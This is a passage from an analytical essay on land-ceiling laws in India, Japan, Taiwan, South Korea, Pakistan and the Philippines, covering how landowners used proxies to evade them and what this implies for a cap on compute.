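| June 1991 | Local official, under the 1973 ceiling of about 18 acres | 868 |
| January 1992 | Appeal to the Commissioner | about 1,118 |

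The 1967 decision let the company keep 1,209 acres, thirty times the ceiling. Of these, 250 acres were for a school of mechanised farming, which the official treated as a separate owner. The Supreme Court later found that the school had never existed as a separate legal entity. The company had sold parcels of the school's land in its own name, which made it difficult to argue that the school owned the land.

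The company said it had orally leased land to fifty people in 1969, but it had no proof. In March 1970 it signed registered agreements with fifty people at 3,000 rupees an acre, and they formed partnerships to hold the land. Between 25 and 27 September 1971, the company signed sale deeds with seventy people, who formed new partnerships.

The judgment gives the total area sold over these three days as 12.5 acres, which would be less than a fifth of an acre per buyer. The figure may instead be the area each buyer bought, since 70 buyers with 12.5 acres each would have 875 acres, close to the 868 that the official declared surplus in 1991.

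By then the reference date had passed, although the law that set it was only passed two years later. The company also had public warning, since a minister had announced the outlines of the new ceiling policy on 4 August, seven weeks before the sales, according to the record of the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 1971).

The company's own records helped to expose the scheme. A board resolution showed that the company had made the sales because it expected a lower ceiling. The managing partner of one of the partnerships had attended a board meeting, and most of the buyers had close ties to him or to one other man. The company's balance sheet also did not properly account for the money. The courts concluded that the company had sold to related parties only to evade the new law. A family that transferred land to a cousin by private agreement would have left less evidence.

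The company also tried to use its proxy as a defence. It argued that the case was void because officials had sent their notices to Escorts Farms, when the true holder was the company to which the state had originally granted the land. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that Escorts Farms was only the apparent holder and that a ruling against an apparent holder also binds the real one. Without this rule, the state would have had to identify the real owner before starting a case.

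Another part of the judgment favours owners who use many proxies. The court held that buyers have a right to a hearing because they may lose the land. This protects honest buyers, but it also gives an owner with seventy nominees seventy parties who can object. In this case the court did not send the matter back, because the High Court had already heard the buyers.

Delay itself benefited the company, because it could go on using the land. The High Court had ordered it to pay one million rupees for this use. For 1,118 acres over the seventeen years the court counted, that is about 53 rupees an acre a year, less than 2 percent of the price per acre in the 1970 agreements. The Supreme Court cancelled the payment because the act required officials to assess such damages in separate proceedings.

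The judgment also cites the same court's 1995 decision in a case from Andhra Pradesh. A company and its partners had used agreements of sale to keep about 900 acres out of the ceiling's reach, and officials had overlooked it through "negligence or otherwise". The Supreme Court took up the matter on its own initiative and ordered the land tribunal to reopen the partners' declarations. Unlike the Uttar Pradesh case, which officials had at least kept alive, this scheme would have succeeded if the judges had not noticed it.

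### What the ceilings yielded

The national totals are small, and the amount of declared surplus has shrunk since the 1980s.

| Date | Declared surplus (million acres) | Taken by the state | Distributed | Recipients (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.45 | – | 4.34 | – |
| End of 2009 | 6.99 | 6.14 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| December 2015 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.78 |

The 1986 figures come from *Distribution of agricultural land*, a Rajya Sabha exchange in which the minister said the states had distributed 58 percent of the declared surplus. Another 19.5 percent was in litigation, almost 6 percent was unfit for cultivation, and nearly 5 percent was "not available for distribution". A member asked what the last category meant, but Question Hour ended before the minister could reply.

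The minister also put the declared surplus at about 1 percent of India's cultivable land. This looks too low, since the 7.45 million acres declared surplus are about 1.7 percent of India's roughly 450 million cultivable acres. One percent is closer to the share that the states had distributed.

The 2009 figures are from the Lok Sabha's *Ceiling on Land Holdings* (2010). Chaturvedi (2016), in *Land Reforms Fail; 5% of India's Farmers Control 32% Land*, obtained the December 2015 figures through a freedom of information request. Recipients had received an average of 0.88 acres each, and more than half of them lived in West Bengal. The process had almost stopped by then. States had declared about 150,000 acres surplus a year between 1973 and 2002, but the total changed by only about 4,000 acres a year after that. Chaturvedi attributes fluctuations in the totals to disputes over how much land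 to take, courts that returned land to its owners, and land unfit for farming. Land in litigation rose from 920,000 acres in 2007 to 1.14 million in 2009.

The records contain obvious errors. Chaturvedi found that they showed Punjab taking 87,207 acres after declaring only 11,086 surplus, and Karnataka distributing more land than it had declared surplus or taken. National totals are also inconsistent. Ministers' figures to the Lok Sabha showed that 5.74 million people had received land by September 2013. The Lok Sabha's *Land Reform Programmes* (2015) gives a lower total of 5.73 million for February 2015, although the area distributed had grown slightly.

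Estimates of how much surplus land honest enforcement would have yielded vary widely. In the Lok Sabha (1979), a member cited a government estimate of 6.86 million acres, of which the states had declared about 4.47 million. By 1986 they had declared more than the full estimate. According to Chaturvedi, the academy that published Ashokvardhan's book estimated 51.9 million acres, of which the states had declared 13 percent by 2015.

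Rai told the Lok Sabha that Uttar Pradesh, his own state, had obtained less than a tenth of the land it had promised from its first ceiling and less than a fifth from its second. He was criticising the government and gave no acreages, so his fractions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a large shortfall.

Much of the missing surplus may be land that legislators chose to let owners keep, rather than land kept through evasion. In the example of the family with 100 acres, Delhi's rule for sons legally reduces the surplus from 82 acres to 46, and a higher limit for dry land can reduce it to nothing. Genuine early sales and ordinary inheritance also reduced large holdings without adding to the official totals.

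Chaturvedi's headline figure, that 5 percent of farmers control 32 percent of the land, has a similar weakness. The 5 percent includes everyone with more than about 10 acres, and many of them were within the legal limit.

The totals can also overstate the ceilings' success. Halder said landlords often kept effective control of their excess land after a reform because they had influence over officials and villages. Where that happened, the state counted land as distributed although the same landlord still controlled it.

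## Why land reform held in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Landlords in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also had sons, servants and friendly village officials, and many tried the same evasions as landlords in India. Even so, the three reforms redistributed 30 to 40 percent of cultivated land and affected about two-thirds of rural households, according to World Politics Review's *Cultivating Equality*. Indian states distributed about 1 percent of their cultivated land.

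| | Japan | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling law | October 1946 | January 1953 | 1949, revised 1950 |
| Land a resident landlord could keep | about 1 hectare of rented land | 3 hectares of medium paddy | about 3 hectares |
| Price of the land, in annual harvests | 2.5, falling below 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Main transfers | 1947–50 | 1953 | from 1950 |
| Land moved (hectares) | 1.9 million | 139,000 | about 570,000 |
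| Share of farmland under tenants | 46% to about 10% | 41% to 10% | – |

### Japan's weak first law

After Japan surrendered in August 1945, American forces occupied the country under General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP, a name also used for his headquarters). About two-thirds of farm households rented at least part of their land. Rents took 50 to 70 percent of the crop, according to *Land Reform in Japan* by Williamson (1951), a former deputy chief of SCAP's agriculture division.

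MacArthur told the prime minister in October 1945 that he expected land reform, but left the details to the Japanese. *Land Reform in Japan* (Grad, 1948) describes how the Ministry of Agriculture then drafted a bill that let a landlord keep three cho (a cho is 2.45 acres, or about one hectare). The bill would have transferred 1.5 million of the 2.6 million cho of rented land to tenants. The cabinet raised the limit to five cho, which exempted some 222,000 more owners and cut the expected transfer to 950,000 cho.

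Even that estimate was optimistic, because the limit applied to individuals, not families. A father with 15 cho could give five to each of two sons, and the family would lose no land. The bill also counted a landlord as resident if he lived in a neighbouring village, let landlords bargain directly with their tenants, and allowed five years for the whole process.

On 9 December SCAP ordered the government to ensure that "those who till the soil of Japan" had a fairer chance to enjoy its fruits. Parliament passed the weak bill anyway, apparently hoping it would be enough. SCAP rejected it, and in March 1946 rejected a second plan. Grad credited SCAP's experts with almost all the improvements in the law that passed on 21 October 1946, and thought Japanese legislators would not have passed it unprompted.

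### How the second law worked

The state now took all the land of absentee landlords. A resident landlord could keep one cho of rented land on average, ranging from 0.6 in Hiroshima to 1.5 in Aomori. The limit was four cho in Hokkaido, where farms were larger. Owners who farmed their own land could keep three cho on average, or more if the family could work it without hired labour or if dividing it would reduce the yield. Companies lost any farmland that did not contribute directly to their main business, so a landlord could not gain a new allowance by founding a company.

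The limit applied to the household, so the father with 15 cho could no longer use his wife or the sons at home as proxies. By the formula given earlier, he had needed two proxies under the first law and needed fourteen under the second. Few landlords could find that many trustworthy households.

The treatment of absentees also simplified enforcement. Grad describes a Mr Ambe, who owned 40 cho in and around the town of Fukaya. He could keep one cho inside the town limits but lost everything in the surrounding villages, including fields closer to his house than some of his land in town. Although this looks arbitrary, it spared officials from adding up an owner's land across the country. In each village, they only had to establish whether he lived there and, if so, how much land he rented out there.

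The procedure had six steps.

1. A village land committee established who had owned and who had farmed each plot on 23 November 1945, the day newspapers reported the cabinet's plan.
2. It drew up a purchase plan and set a price for each plot, within a national maximum. Owners could appeal to a prefectural committee and in some cases to the courts.
3. The state bought the land and paid mainly in 24-year bonds.
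4. The committee checked the boundaries and title with the tax office and the land registry, and registered the state as owner.
5. The state sold the plot, normally to the tenant who had farmed it on the reference date. He could pay at once or over 24 years.
6. Any later sale of farmland needed the committee's approval.

Landlord and tenant therefore each dealt with the state and no longer had to agree on anything. About 30 million parcels changed hands, each with two entries in the land register, and officials had almost finished registering them by March 1950.

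This took a great deal of administration, which Williamson says cost 13.5 billion yen up to June 1950, two-thirds of it for the village committees. Grad had valued the land at roughly 12 billion yen at official prices, so the state spent about as much on running the reform as on the land, though in yen that had lost much of their value.

By July 1950 the Japanese state had resold 4.67 million acres of farmland. Williamson says this reduced the share farmed by tenants from 46 to 11 percent. He appears to have calculated the 11 percent by subtracting the resold land from the 6.3 million acres that tenants had farmed, which would miss any land that landlords had taken back or let in secret. But Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, which uses official land statistics, also gives a figure of around 10 percent, and *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) gives 9.9 percent.

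### Half the seats for tenants

Japan had more than 11,000 village land committees. In each village, tenants elected five members, landlords three and owner-farmers two. Tenants therefore had only half of the elected seats, though people sometimes describe the committees as having a tenant majority. Grad also mentions three members chosen as "learned and experienced persons". On a committee of thirteen, tenants needed two more votes for a majority. Owner-farmers were the obvious allies, since few of them had enough land to lose any.

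Grad thought the landlords should have had no seats. He also objected that members received no salary, which kept poor farmers from serving and left others open to secret payments.

Landlords kept much of their influence. *The Role of Peasant Organisations in the Japanese Land Reform* (Huizer 1971), which draws heavily on the sociologist Ronald Dore's book about the reform, reports that landlords chaired 39 percent of the committees, owner-farmers 34.5 percent and tenants 25 percent. But nearly three-quarters of the landlords on the committees owned less than five hectares, so most were not large landowners.

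A committee's composition mattered most when a landlord wanted his land back, because the new law required the committee's consent to remove a tenant. Dore judged committees mainly by how they handled these requests, since a landlord who could threaten eviction could make a tenant pay him illegally for land that the state was selling cheaply. A committee under the landlords' influence could give them similar leverage by letting each landlord choose which plots to keep, because every tenant then had reason to fear that his own plot would be among them. Committees controlled by tenants gave landlords little chance to apply this pressure.

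The committees also had information that officials in a distant capital lacked. Ladejinsky (1964), in *Agrarian Reform in Asia*, thought peasants should help enforce reform because they know who owns what in their village. In Uttar Pradesh, by contrast, the procedure began with the owner's own list of his land. Ladejinsky was an American agricultural expert whom The Foreign Service Journal (2026) calls the main architect of Japan's reform, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

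### What Japanese landlords tried

Almost a year passed between the cabinet's first plan and the final law. In that time, some landlords evicted tenants and claimed to be farmers themselves. Others set up their children on separate farms, or sold land to dummy buyers who would resell it to the tenants at a high price.

Eviction was the most common method for which there are figures. By the middle of 1946 landlords had demanded land back in an estimated 250,000 cases, and tenants had contested only about 23,000. Many tenants depended on the landlord for firewood or for help in a bad year, and they could not be sure that the new law would last. By 1949 landlords had made a total of 560,000 demands, and tenants had contested 147,000. Landlords lost a little over half of the contested cases, and a quarter ended in compromise.

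The share of cases that tenants contested rose from 9 percent before mid-1946 to 40 percent afterwards, if the later totals include the earlier cases. By then tenants had a stronger law, elected committees and a revived peasant union, which had about 1.2 million members by 1947.

The reference date let committees reverse much of what landlords had already done. In a hypothetical case from Grad, a landlord evicts the tenants from his ten cho after hearing the news. He sells four cho on the black market, sets up his son on three and farms the last three himself. The committee treats him as the landlord he was on 23 November 1945. It takes back four cho from the buyers, three from the son and two from the landlord, and gives all nine to the former tenants.

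In a real case from the village of Nakaze, a landowner who lived in Tokyo should have lost all his land there. But he secretly sold much of it at 8,000 yen per tan (a tenth of a cho), more than ten times the official price of about 760 yen, and kept two cho that he farmed with hired workers. The committee did nothing, and when Grad wrote, the evicted tenants were asking American military officials to intervene.

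Institutions tried to evade the law too. In January 1948 the *New York Times* described abbots who drove out their tenants and sent monks and acolytes to farm the temple land. The ministry had made this more attractive two months earlier, when it classed temples, shrines and churches as absentee landlords but let them buy their land back if officials judged them able and willing to farm it.

It is hard to say how much land these methods saved. The farm statistics for August 1947 show 1.98 million cho under tenants, about 600,000 less than the government's estimate in 1945. Yet by March 1948 the state had sold only 281,000 cho. Farmers also under-reported their land to avoid tax, so evictions and private sales probably explain only part of the difference.

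Landlords could still abuse the tenancies that remained. The law limited rents to 25 percent of the crop on paddy and 15 percent on dry fields, but an owner could end a lease if it seemed reasonable for him to farm the land himself. Grad expected landlords to use the threat of eviction to collect secret rents above the limit. An owner could also let land in secret while claiming to farm it. Ouchi thinks landlord-tenant relations had almost ceased to matter by the mid-1960s, though official statistics are unlikely to show leases that both sides hid. He also notes that about a third of the increase in owner-farmed land after 1950 came from landlords who took fields back from tenants.

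The law also left forests and wasteland mostly untouched. Private owners held 10.5 million cho of such land in 1936, nearly four times the area of rented farmland. In mountain villages, a tenant could come to own his fields and still need his former landlord's permission to cut wood.

### Why evasion did not defeat the law

Japan's land reform should have been very vulnerable to evasion, since landlords received almost nothing for their land and faced only small fines. In autumn 1945 the official price of a tan of paddy would have bought about 760 kilograms of rice at the government's price, or two and a half harvests from the same field. The price of land stayed fixed while inflation raised the price of rice roughly fortyfold, so by 1950 the same money bought about 18 kilograms. Landlords sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1956 that the reform was constitutional.

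Courts could fine offenders up to 500 yen and imprison them for up to six months. A labourer earned 500 yen in a few days in 1948, and the Nakaze landowner received sixteen times that amount for a single tan.

Grad calculated that a large landlord received less than 2 percent of what his land would have sold for in 1937. If we ignore prison and assume proxies cost as little as in the earlier chip example, hiding land at that rate of payment is profitable unless the chance of discovery exceeds 97 percent.

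Tenants could make discovery that likely. Suppose a landlord has k tenants, each with a chance r of objecting, and that one objection is enough to make the committee check all his land. The chance of discovery is then

p = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

At the early objection rate of 9 percent, the chance (p) that at least one of five tenants objects is about 38 percent. At the later rate of 40 percent, it is about 92 percent with five tenants and over 99 percent with ten. These figures overstate the risk, because neighbours did not decide independently and some committees ignored complaints. Large landlords still had more to fear than small ones, because each extra tenant was another person who knew the truth and stood to gain land by telling it.

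Wartime controls had also weakened the landlords before the reform began. Tenants had to deliver their rent in rice to the government, which then paid the landlord. By the end of 1945 it paid landlords 55 yen for an amount of rice that earned the grower 300. The government had frozen land prices, and every sale needed official permission. Grad thinks evasion before the law did not become more widespread mainly because there was no free market in land.

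### Taiwan made land less worth keeping

Taiwan's government imposed the ceiling last. Taiwan Today's *Steps in the Implementation of Land Reform in Taiwan* (1953), an official account, sets out three steps: a limit on rents in 1949, the sale of public land, and then the transfer of private land to tenants.

Taiwan's first step capped rents at 37.5 percent of the main crop and gave tenants six-year leases. The class of a plot determined its standard yield and so its maximum rent, and according to Taiwan Today, landlords complained that officials had classified their land inaccurately. Ladejinsky writes that in practice tenants could stay even after a lease ended. A landlord who expected a ceiling on landholdings therefore could not easily evict his tenants and claim to farm the land himself, as many landlords did in Japan. The price of land fell sharply, and landlords competed to sell.

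Beginning in 1951, Taiwan's government sold public land to the tenants who farmed it. Much of this land had belonged to Japanese owners during colonial rule, according to Kim and Wang. The sales also gave officials practice, and King, in *Taiwan*, calls them a pilot stage for the last step of the reform. By one count in Taiwan Today, some 200,000 families eventually bought more than 95 percent of about 100,000 hectares.

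Before the third step of Taiwan's reform, officials surveyed the ownership and use of every farm plot on the island, as Taiwan Today reports, so they could add up all the land each owner rented out. Land registers normally list plots by village, so someone who rents out two hectares in each of four villages appears to be below a three-hectare limit in every one. Only a list by owner shows that he has eight hectares, five over the limit. Taiwan needed this list because, unlike Japan, it did not take all land outside the owner's home village.

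A list of land by owner does not expose nominees, because they look like any other small owner on it. Ladejinsky says that Taiwan, like Japan, counted a household's land together and retroactively set how much the household could keep. This would have dealt with late transfers and with land held in the names of wives and children at home. To identify a nominee outside the household, officials still needed someone who knew who received the rent.

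Taiwan's law passed in January 1953, after landlords had lobbied hard during drafting. It let a landlord keep three hectares of medium-grade paddy or six of dry land. The paddy limit was three times the usual allowance for rented land in Japan. By December the government had bought and resold 139,240 hectares to 194,823 families.

Taiwan paid landlords two and a half times the annual main crop, the same multiple as Japan's price in 1945. It kept the value of this payment from collapsing by linking it to crops. Landlords received 70 percent in bonds that the state redeemed in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years at 4 percent interest, and 30 percent in shares of four state companies. At the maximum legal rent, two and a half harvests equalled almost seven years' income from the land. The rent limit had already reduced that income, so keeping the land was less attractive than in 1948.

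Sources disagree about how well landlords did. Ladejinsky says the method worked well for everyone and that those who kept their shares profited when the price rose. Chiang and colleagues put the compensation at about 32 percent of market value and add that the state overvalued the bonds and shares, which most holders found hard to sell. With compensation at 32 percent, the chance of discovery needed to deter evasion is about 67 percent by the earlier arithmetic, compared with 97 percent in Japan. If the bonds and shares were worth less than their face value, the required chance would be higher.

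Japanese landlords made 560,000 demands for the return of land, so Ladejinsky's claim that there were "no evasions" in Japan or Taiwan is plainly wrong about Japan. Most descriptions of Taiwan's procedure come from the government or its advisers, so the lack of similar figures for Taiwan is only weak evidence that nobody evaded the law.

### South Korea's landlords sold first

South Korea's reform had two stages. Between 1945 and 1948, the American military government and Korean authorities transferred to tenants the land that Japanese owners had held during the colonial period. This was 29.6 percent of all tenanted land, according to Chiang and colleagues. The second stage dealt with Korean landlords. Each farming household could keep three chungbo (a chungbo is the same size as a cho), and the state took the rest at a fixed price.

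Conservative resistance delayed the second law until 1949, and the government revised it in 1950. Landlords had more than four years after the end of Japanese rule to prepare, and they had watched the state sell the Japanese estates. Many sold their land privately before the law could apply to it.

South Korea was still carrying out its land reform when war began in June 1950. According to an October 1950 telegram in U.S. State Department records, tenants who had planted rice that spring were becoming owners of their fields. They were to pay 30 percent of a year's crop annually for five years, or one and a half harvests in total.

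The state distributed 577,000 chungbo to more than 1.6 million farmers, which was only about 70 percent of the land it aimed to distribute, according to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*. That implies a goal of roughly 820,000 chungbo, about 250,000 of which the state never distributed. The reform therefore fell well short as a programme of compulsory purchase. But private sales before the law also transferred a large area, and where the buyer was the tenant, the land still reached the person the law was meant to help.

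Ladejinsky judged South Korea's reform less favorably, writing in 1964 that the country had redistributed much land "but with results far from satisfactory". He reserved his praise for Japan and Taiwan.

### Real sales and nominee transfers

A landlord can get below the ceiling by selling land to his tenant or by putting it in a servant's name, and the land register may show the same kind of entry for both. The difference is who controls the land afterwards. The evidence for that is who farms it, who keeps the crop, whether the buyer paid, and whether the seller can take it back.

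| What the landlord does | Who controls the land afterwards | Effect on the aim of spreading ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Puts it in a nominee's name | The landlord | Defeats it |
| Evicts the tenant and farms it himself | The landlord | Defeats it, though tenancy falls on paper |
| Gives it to a son who farms independently | The son | Serves it a little, but the land stays in the family |
| Evicts the tenant and sells to another small farmer | The buyer | Spreads ownership but harms the tenant |
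| Sells to the tenant at a black-market price | The tenant | Serves it, at the tenant's expense |
| Sells to the tenant at a fair price | The tenant | Serves it |

The second row is a warning about statistics. A government that measures success by the fall in tenancy will count an eviction as progress.

Secret payments are a less clear case. Tenants in several Japanese prefectures paid their landlords more than the law allowed. Grad was inclined to tolerate this if the payment was in money and ended the relationship, since inflation would soon wipe out any debt. He objected to deals that kept the tenant dependent. This fits Lipton's argument that avoiding a ceiling can sometimes serve the ceiling's purpose, but only if the buyer really becomes independent of the seller.

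A reference date does not make these distinctions. In Grad's example, the committee took land back even from people who had paid for it, because the law was meant specifically to help those who were tenants in November 1945. A cap meant only to reduce large holdings could let such sales stand. Uttar Pradesh let sales stand if someone could prove good faith, but officials and courts then had to decide which sales were genuine, and the Escorts Farms case took decades.

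After the main transfers, Japan adopted a better solution, in which village committees checked buyers before a sale instead of investigating them years later. Under an order of September 1950, a landowner who exceeded the limit had to offer the excess to bidders whom the committee had certified as farmers below the limit. The price was not controlled, but the state promised to buy at a minimum price if nobody bid. A buyer could still be a nominee, but he had to convince neighbours, who would see who was working the land.

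### What another law could copy

All three governments set low ceilings, made the transfer compulsory and fixed the price themselves. A legislature elsewhere can copy these rules, along with Japan's and Taiwan's practice of counting land by household and disregarding late transfers. It can also pay owners in something that keeps its value, and limit the income from an asset before capping how much of it anyone may own. Speed also depends partly on how the law is drafted. SCAP cut Japan's timetable from five years to about two. The work overran by more than a year but finished before the occupation ended in 1952.

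Good records are harder to copy because they take years to compile. Japan's tax offices used an official rental value for almost every plot. In Korea, the colonial government had surveyed and registered land in the 1910s, according to K-Developedia, a Korean archive on economic development. Taiwan had to do its own survey, but was able to do it before announcing which owners would lose which land. Ladejinsky lists poor land records among India's main handicaps.

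Political circumstances that no law can create helped these reforms hold. Americans ruled Japan and southern Korea when reform began there. Taiwan's rulers had arrived from mainland China and had few ties to local landowners. War had disrupted all three societies, and in Japan it had already separated landlords from their crops. Governments also feared that poor tenants would turn to communism, as peasants had in China. Taiwan had an authoritarian military government. Ladejinsky says landlords there and in Japan stayed peaceful because they knew that open resistance would bring harsh punishment.

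Almost every surplus plot already had a tenant, and this is the circumstance most relevant to proxies. Cox and Munro-Faure note that tenants in all three reforms received the land they had been farming. Nobody had to find new owners, move families or teach them to farm, and the tenants, who stood to gain the land, could usually tell officials who had been collecting the rent.

A law on compute could create a similar role for customers who rent chips, by giving them a right to buy or keep capacity that a provider holds above its cap. They would know which company they paid, though not necessarily who controlled it. But they would find it harder than Japanese tenants did to take over what they rented. A tenant had often farmed the same field for years and could run it alone immediately, while a cloud customer may use different chips every week and would need a building, power and engineers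 to run them.

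## Was it capacity, politics or the wording of the law?

India's land ceilings redistributed about 1 percent of farmland, while the reforms in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea redistributed 30 to 40 percent. The East Asian governments had better land records, depended less on landlords and passed laws with fewer gaps, so comparing them with India can't show which difference mattered most. The answer matters for a cap on compute because a legislature can copy another country's wording quickly and build up records and staff over some years, but it can't easily change whom the government depends on. The most useful cases are those in which a country had some of these advantages but not others.

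### Rulers who turn on landowners

The political scientist Michael Albertus makes the fullest case for politics in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015). In the chapter *A Theory of Land Reform*, he argues that large-scale redistribution needs a split between rulers and big landowners. Rulers then have three reasons to take the landowners' land. They remove a rival who could threaten them later, show their supporters that they don't rely on the landowners, and can placate poor farmers who might otherwise rebel.

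A split is not enough if other institutions can stop the reform. A later chapter, *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (2015), lists the usual obstacles: a hostile president, a legislature that cuts off funds, officials the landowners control, and judges who strike down the law. Dictators face fewer of these obstacles, so Albertus expects more redistribution under autocracy than under democracy.

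Albertus's data cover all of Latin America from about 1930 to 2008 and more than 45 countries worldwide from 1900 to 2010, according to Kay's (2019) review, *Land Reform in Latin America*. He counts land as redistributed only if the state took it from private owners for less than its market value and gave it to people with little land. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) reports his estimate that Latin American governments redistributed 128 million hectares in this way, more than twice the area of France. Most of the heavily redistributive reforms came under autocrats. But autocrats differed from one another more than democrats did, according to *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, an early draft of Albertus's work. A ruler with few institutions in his way can redistribute land, but he may have no reason to.

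Other researchers dispute the link with autocracy. Ethan Kapstein, whose book on land reform and American foreign policy Kay also reviews, did not find strong evidence for it. Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, coded 372 major reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010 and found that transitions to democracy made pro-poor reforms more likely. This is compatible with Albertus's result, because Bhattacharya et al. count laws and Albertus counts hectares. Hectares are the better measure for studying evasion, because counting laws makes India look like a reformer even though its many ceiling laws moved little land.

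Albertus's later book, *Land Power* (2025), extends the argument to two centuries of upheaval in landownership, which he calls the Great Reshuffle. In an interview with Saleh (2025), in *Land, The First Frontier*, he says that population growth raises demand for land, but that a reshuffle also requires administrative capacity and force, and often happens after a regime that rivals the landowners takes power. So even the leading advocate of the political explanation treats capacity as necessary. The book attributes success to "an alignment of timing, leverage, and ideas", as quoted by Obeng-Odoom (2026), a critical reviewer who thinks its claims do not always match its evidence. This explanation is too vague to predict much, and the earlier book's two conditions are easier to test.

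In a model by Davies and colleagues, an autocrat with land to distribute faces a democratic movement that would share all income equally. Giving a hectare to a poor farmer reduces what the farmer would gain from democracy, and giving it to a member of the elite increases what that person would lose by the same amount. If loyalties stay fixed, the ruler therefore does best to give the land to whichever group has more political influence and more people who might change sides. That group may well be the elite, and the model implies that autocratic reform is more likely to increase inequality where land is already unequally distributed.

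### What Indian officials meant by political will

India's 1973 task force on agrarian relations, chaired by the civil servant P. S. Appu, also blamed politics. It concluded that land reform required hard political decisions and that nobody could expect real progress without political will, which had been lacking. The other causes it named included unorganised peasants, half-hearted officials, lawsuits and poor land records. D. S. Mathur's foreword to Ashokvardhan's book also lists lack of political will among the causes.

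Bardhan and Mookherjee (2009), in *Determinants of Redistributive Politics*, argue that the legal and administrative causes stem from the political one. A government that really wants reform can improve the records, close the loopholes and fight the lawsuits. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because whenever a ceiling fails, one can say that the government didn't want it enough. Albertus's version is easier to test, because an observer can check, before the government acts on land, whether landowners sit in the cabinet.

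### Pakistan's limit on individuals

In 1959 General Ayub Khan's military government, which had no parliament to obstruct it, set Pakistan's first ceiling on land ownership. It limited each owner in West Pakistan to 500 acres of irrigated land or 1,000 acres of unirrigated land. Owners could keep additional land as orchards and give some of the excess to their heirs.

The law limited how much land each person could own, but not how much a family could own. A father with 2,500 irrigated acres could keep all of it in the family by dividing it among himself, his wife and three sons. About 6,000 people owned more than 500 acres each, and the state took land from fewer than 1,000 of them, although some of the others had unirrigated land and were within the limit. The state obtained about 2.5 million acres, or roughly 5 percent of farmland, and much of the land it took was uncultivated. It compensated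 the owners with interest-bearing bonds.

Indian laws that capped individual holdings had the same weakness. They left "practically no limit" to what a family could hold, according to the Supreme Court of India in *Sasanka Sekhar Maity & Ors. Etc. Vs Union of India & Ors* (1980).

Pakistan's later laws weaken the explanation from wording, which the country's case otherwise seems to support. In 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's government cut the limit to 150 irrigated or 300 unirrigated acres and stopped paying compensation. The limit still applied to individuals, although the first law, passed thirteen years earlier, had shown how owners would evade it, and the government obtained less land than Ayub Khan's had. Bhutto came from a large landowning family in Sindh, and landowners were important in his party. A 1977 law lowered the limit again, to 100 irrigated acres, but the army overthrew Bhutto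 that year and the new government did little to enforce it. Legislators may have overlooked the loophole in the first law, but by the third they had probably decided to leave it open.

Ayub Khan's reform also helps separate the two conditions in Albertus's theory, because only one of them was present. His government faced very few institutional obstacles, but it relied on rural notables and had no wish to destroy them. It therefore took only a little land, as the theory predicts for an autocrat who hasn't broken with the landed elite.

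In 1989 the Shariat Appellate Bench of Pakistan's Supreme Court, which reviews laws for conformity with Islam, ended the policy by ruling that compulsory land ceilings were un-Islamic. The Qazalbash Waqf, a religious endowment, had brought the case. After the ruling, owners who had kept their land in relatives' names no longer needed to hide that it was theirs.

### Children and shares in the Philippines

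A democratic government passed the Philippine land reform of 1988. Corazon Aquino had become president two years earlier, after mass protests brought down Ferdinand Marcos, and many members of the new Congress owned land. As in India, legislators made lawful owners of the relatives who usually served as proxies. Their law let a landowner keep five hectares and awarded another three to each child who was at least 15 and either farmed the land or managed it directly. An owner with four such children could keep 17 hectares in the family, more than three times the five-hectare limit.

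The law also let a company that owned farmland keep it and give its workers shares instead. The workers' percentage of the shares had to match the land's percentage of the company's total assets.

The best-known case of this option was Hacienda Luisita, a sugar estate north of Manila that belonged to Aquino's family, the Cojuangcos. In 1988 the family founded a company and transferred the estate's nearly 5,000 hectares of farmland to it. The company valued this land at about 197 million pesos and its total assets at about 591 million, so the workers were due one-third of the shares. Under the same rule, they would have been due all the shares if the company had owned only the land. The family kept two-thirds of the shares and control of the board.

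The workers were also to receive their shares over thirty years, in proportion to the days they worked, so workers got fewer shares if the managers gave them fewer days. Most workers voted for the plan in 1989, and a council under the president approved it. By 2003 groups of workers were petitioning the government to cancel it. At least seven people died in November 2004 when police and soldiers broke up a strike on the estate.

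The council revoked the plan in December 2005, under President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo. Aquino had publicly called on Arroyo to resign five months earlier. This fits the pattern Albertus describes, in which a ruler acts against a landed family after breaking with it, although the workers' petitions and the deaths had also put pressure on the government. The company appealed, but in November 2011 the Supreme Court ordered it to distribute the land to more than 6,000 workers. The court confirmed the order in 2012, when Aquino's son was president.

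The wording clearly mattered here, since the family kept the estate for more than twenty years under an option that Congress had written into the law. But the option was deliberate, and Congress ended it only in 2009. The case also complicates Albertus's view of courts as obstacles. Judges delayed the transfer while they heard the appeal, then ordered it against the interests of a sitting president's family.

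### West Bengal and Kerala

Two Indian states offer a closer test, because they worked under the same constitution and 1972 guidelines as the rest of the country. Both had strong communist parties and well-organised peasants, so if politics explained everything, both should have done much better than other states.

By 1992 West Bengal had distributed 6.72 percent of its farmed area, five times the national average of 1.34 percent, according to figures from Appu that Bardhan and Mookherjee cite. Its law was also tighter than most. From 1971 a family of five or fewer could hold at most five hectares of irrigated land, and no family could hold more than seven. The law disregarded transfers made after 7 August 1969, the day the state published a bill that first proposed counting land by family. Owners needed written permission to transfer land until officials had taken their surplus.

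Even with these rules, the law was hard to enforce. About half of landholders never filed the required return listing their land, and officials struggled to establish who belonged to which family. The land records listed plots but not each household's total holdings. Bardhan and Mookherjee tried to compile household totals from these records for their research and gave up. Instead, they interviewed three or four elders in each village, and the resulting figures closely matched official surveys for the state as a whole. Neighbours could therefore supply information missing from the records, as they had in Japan.

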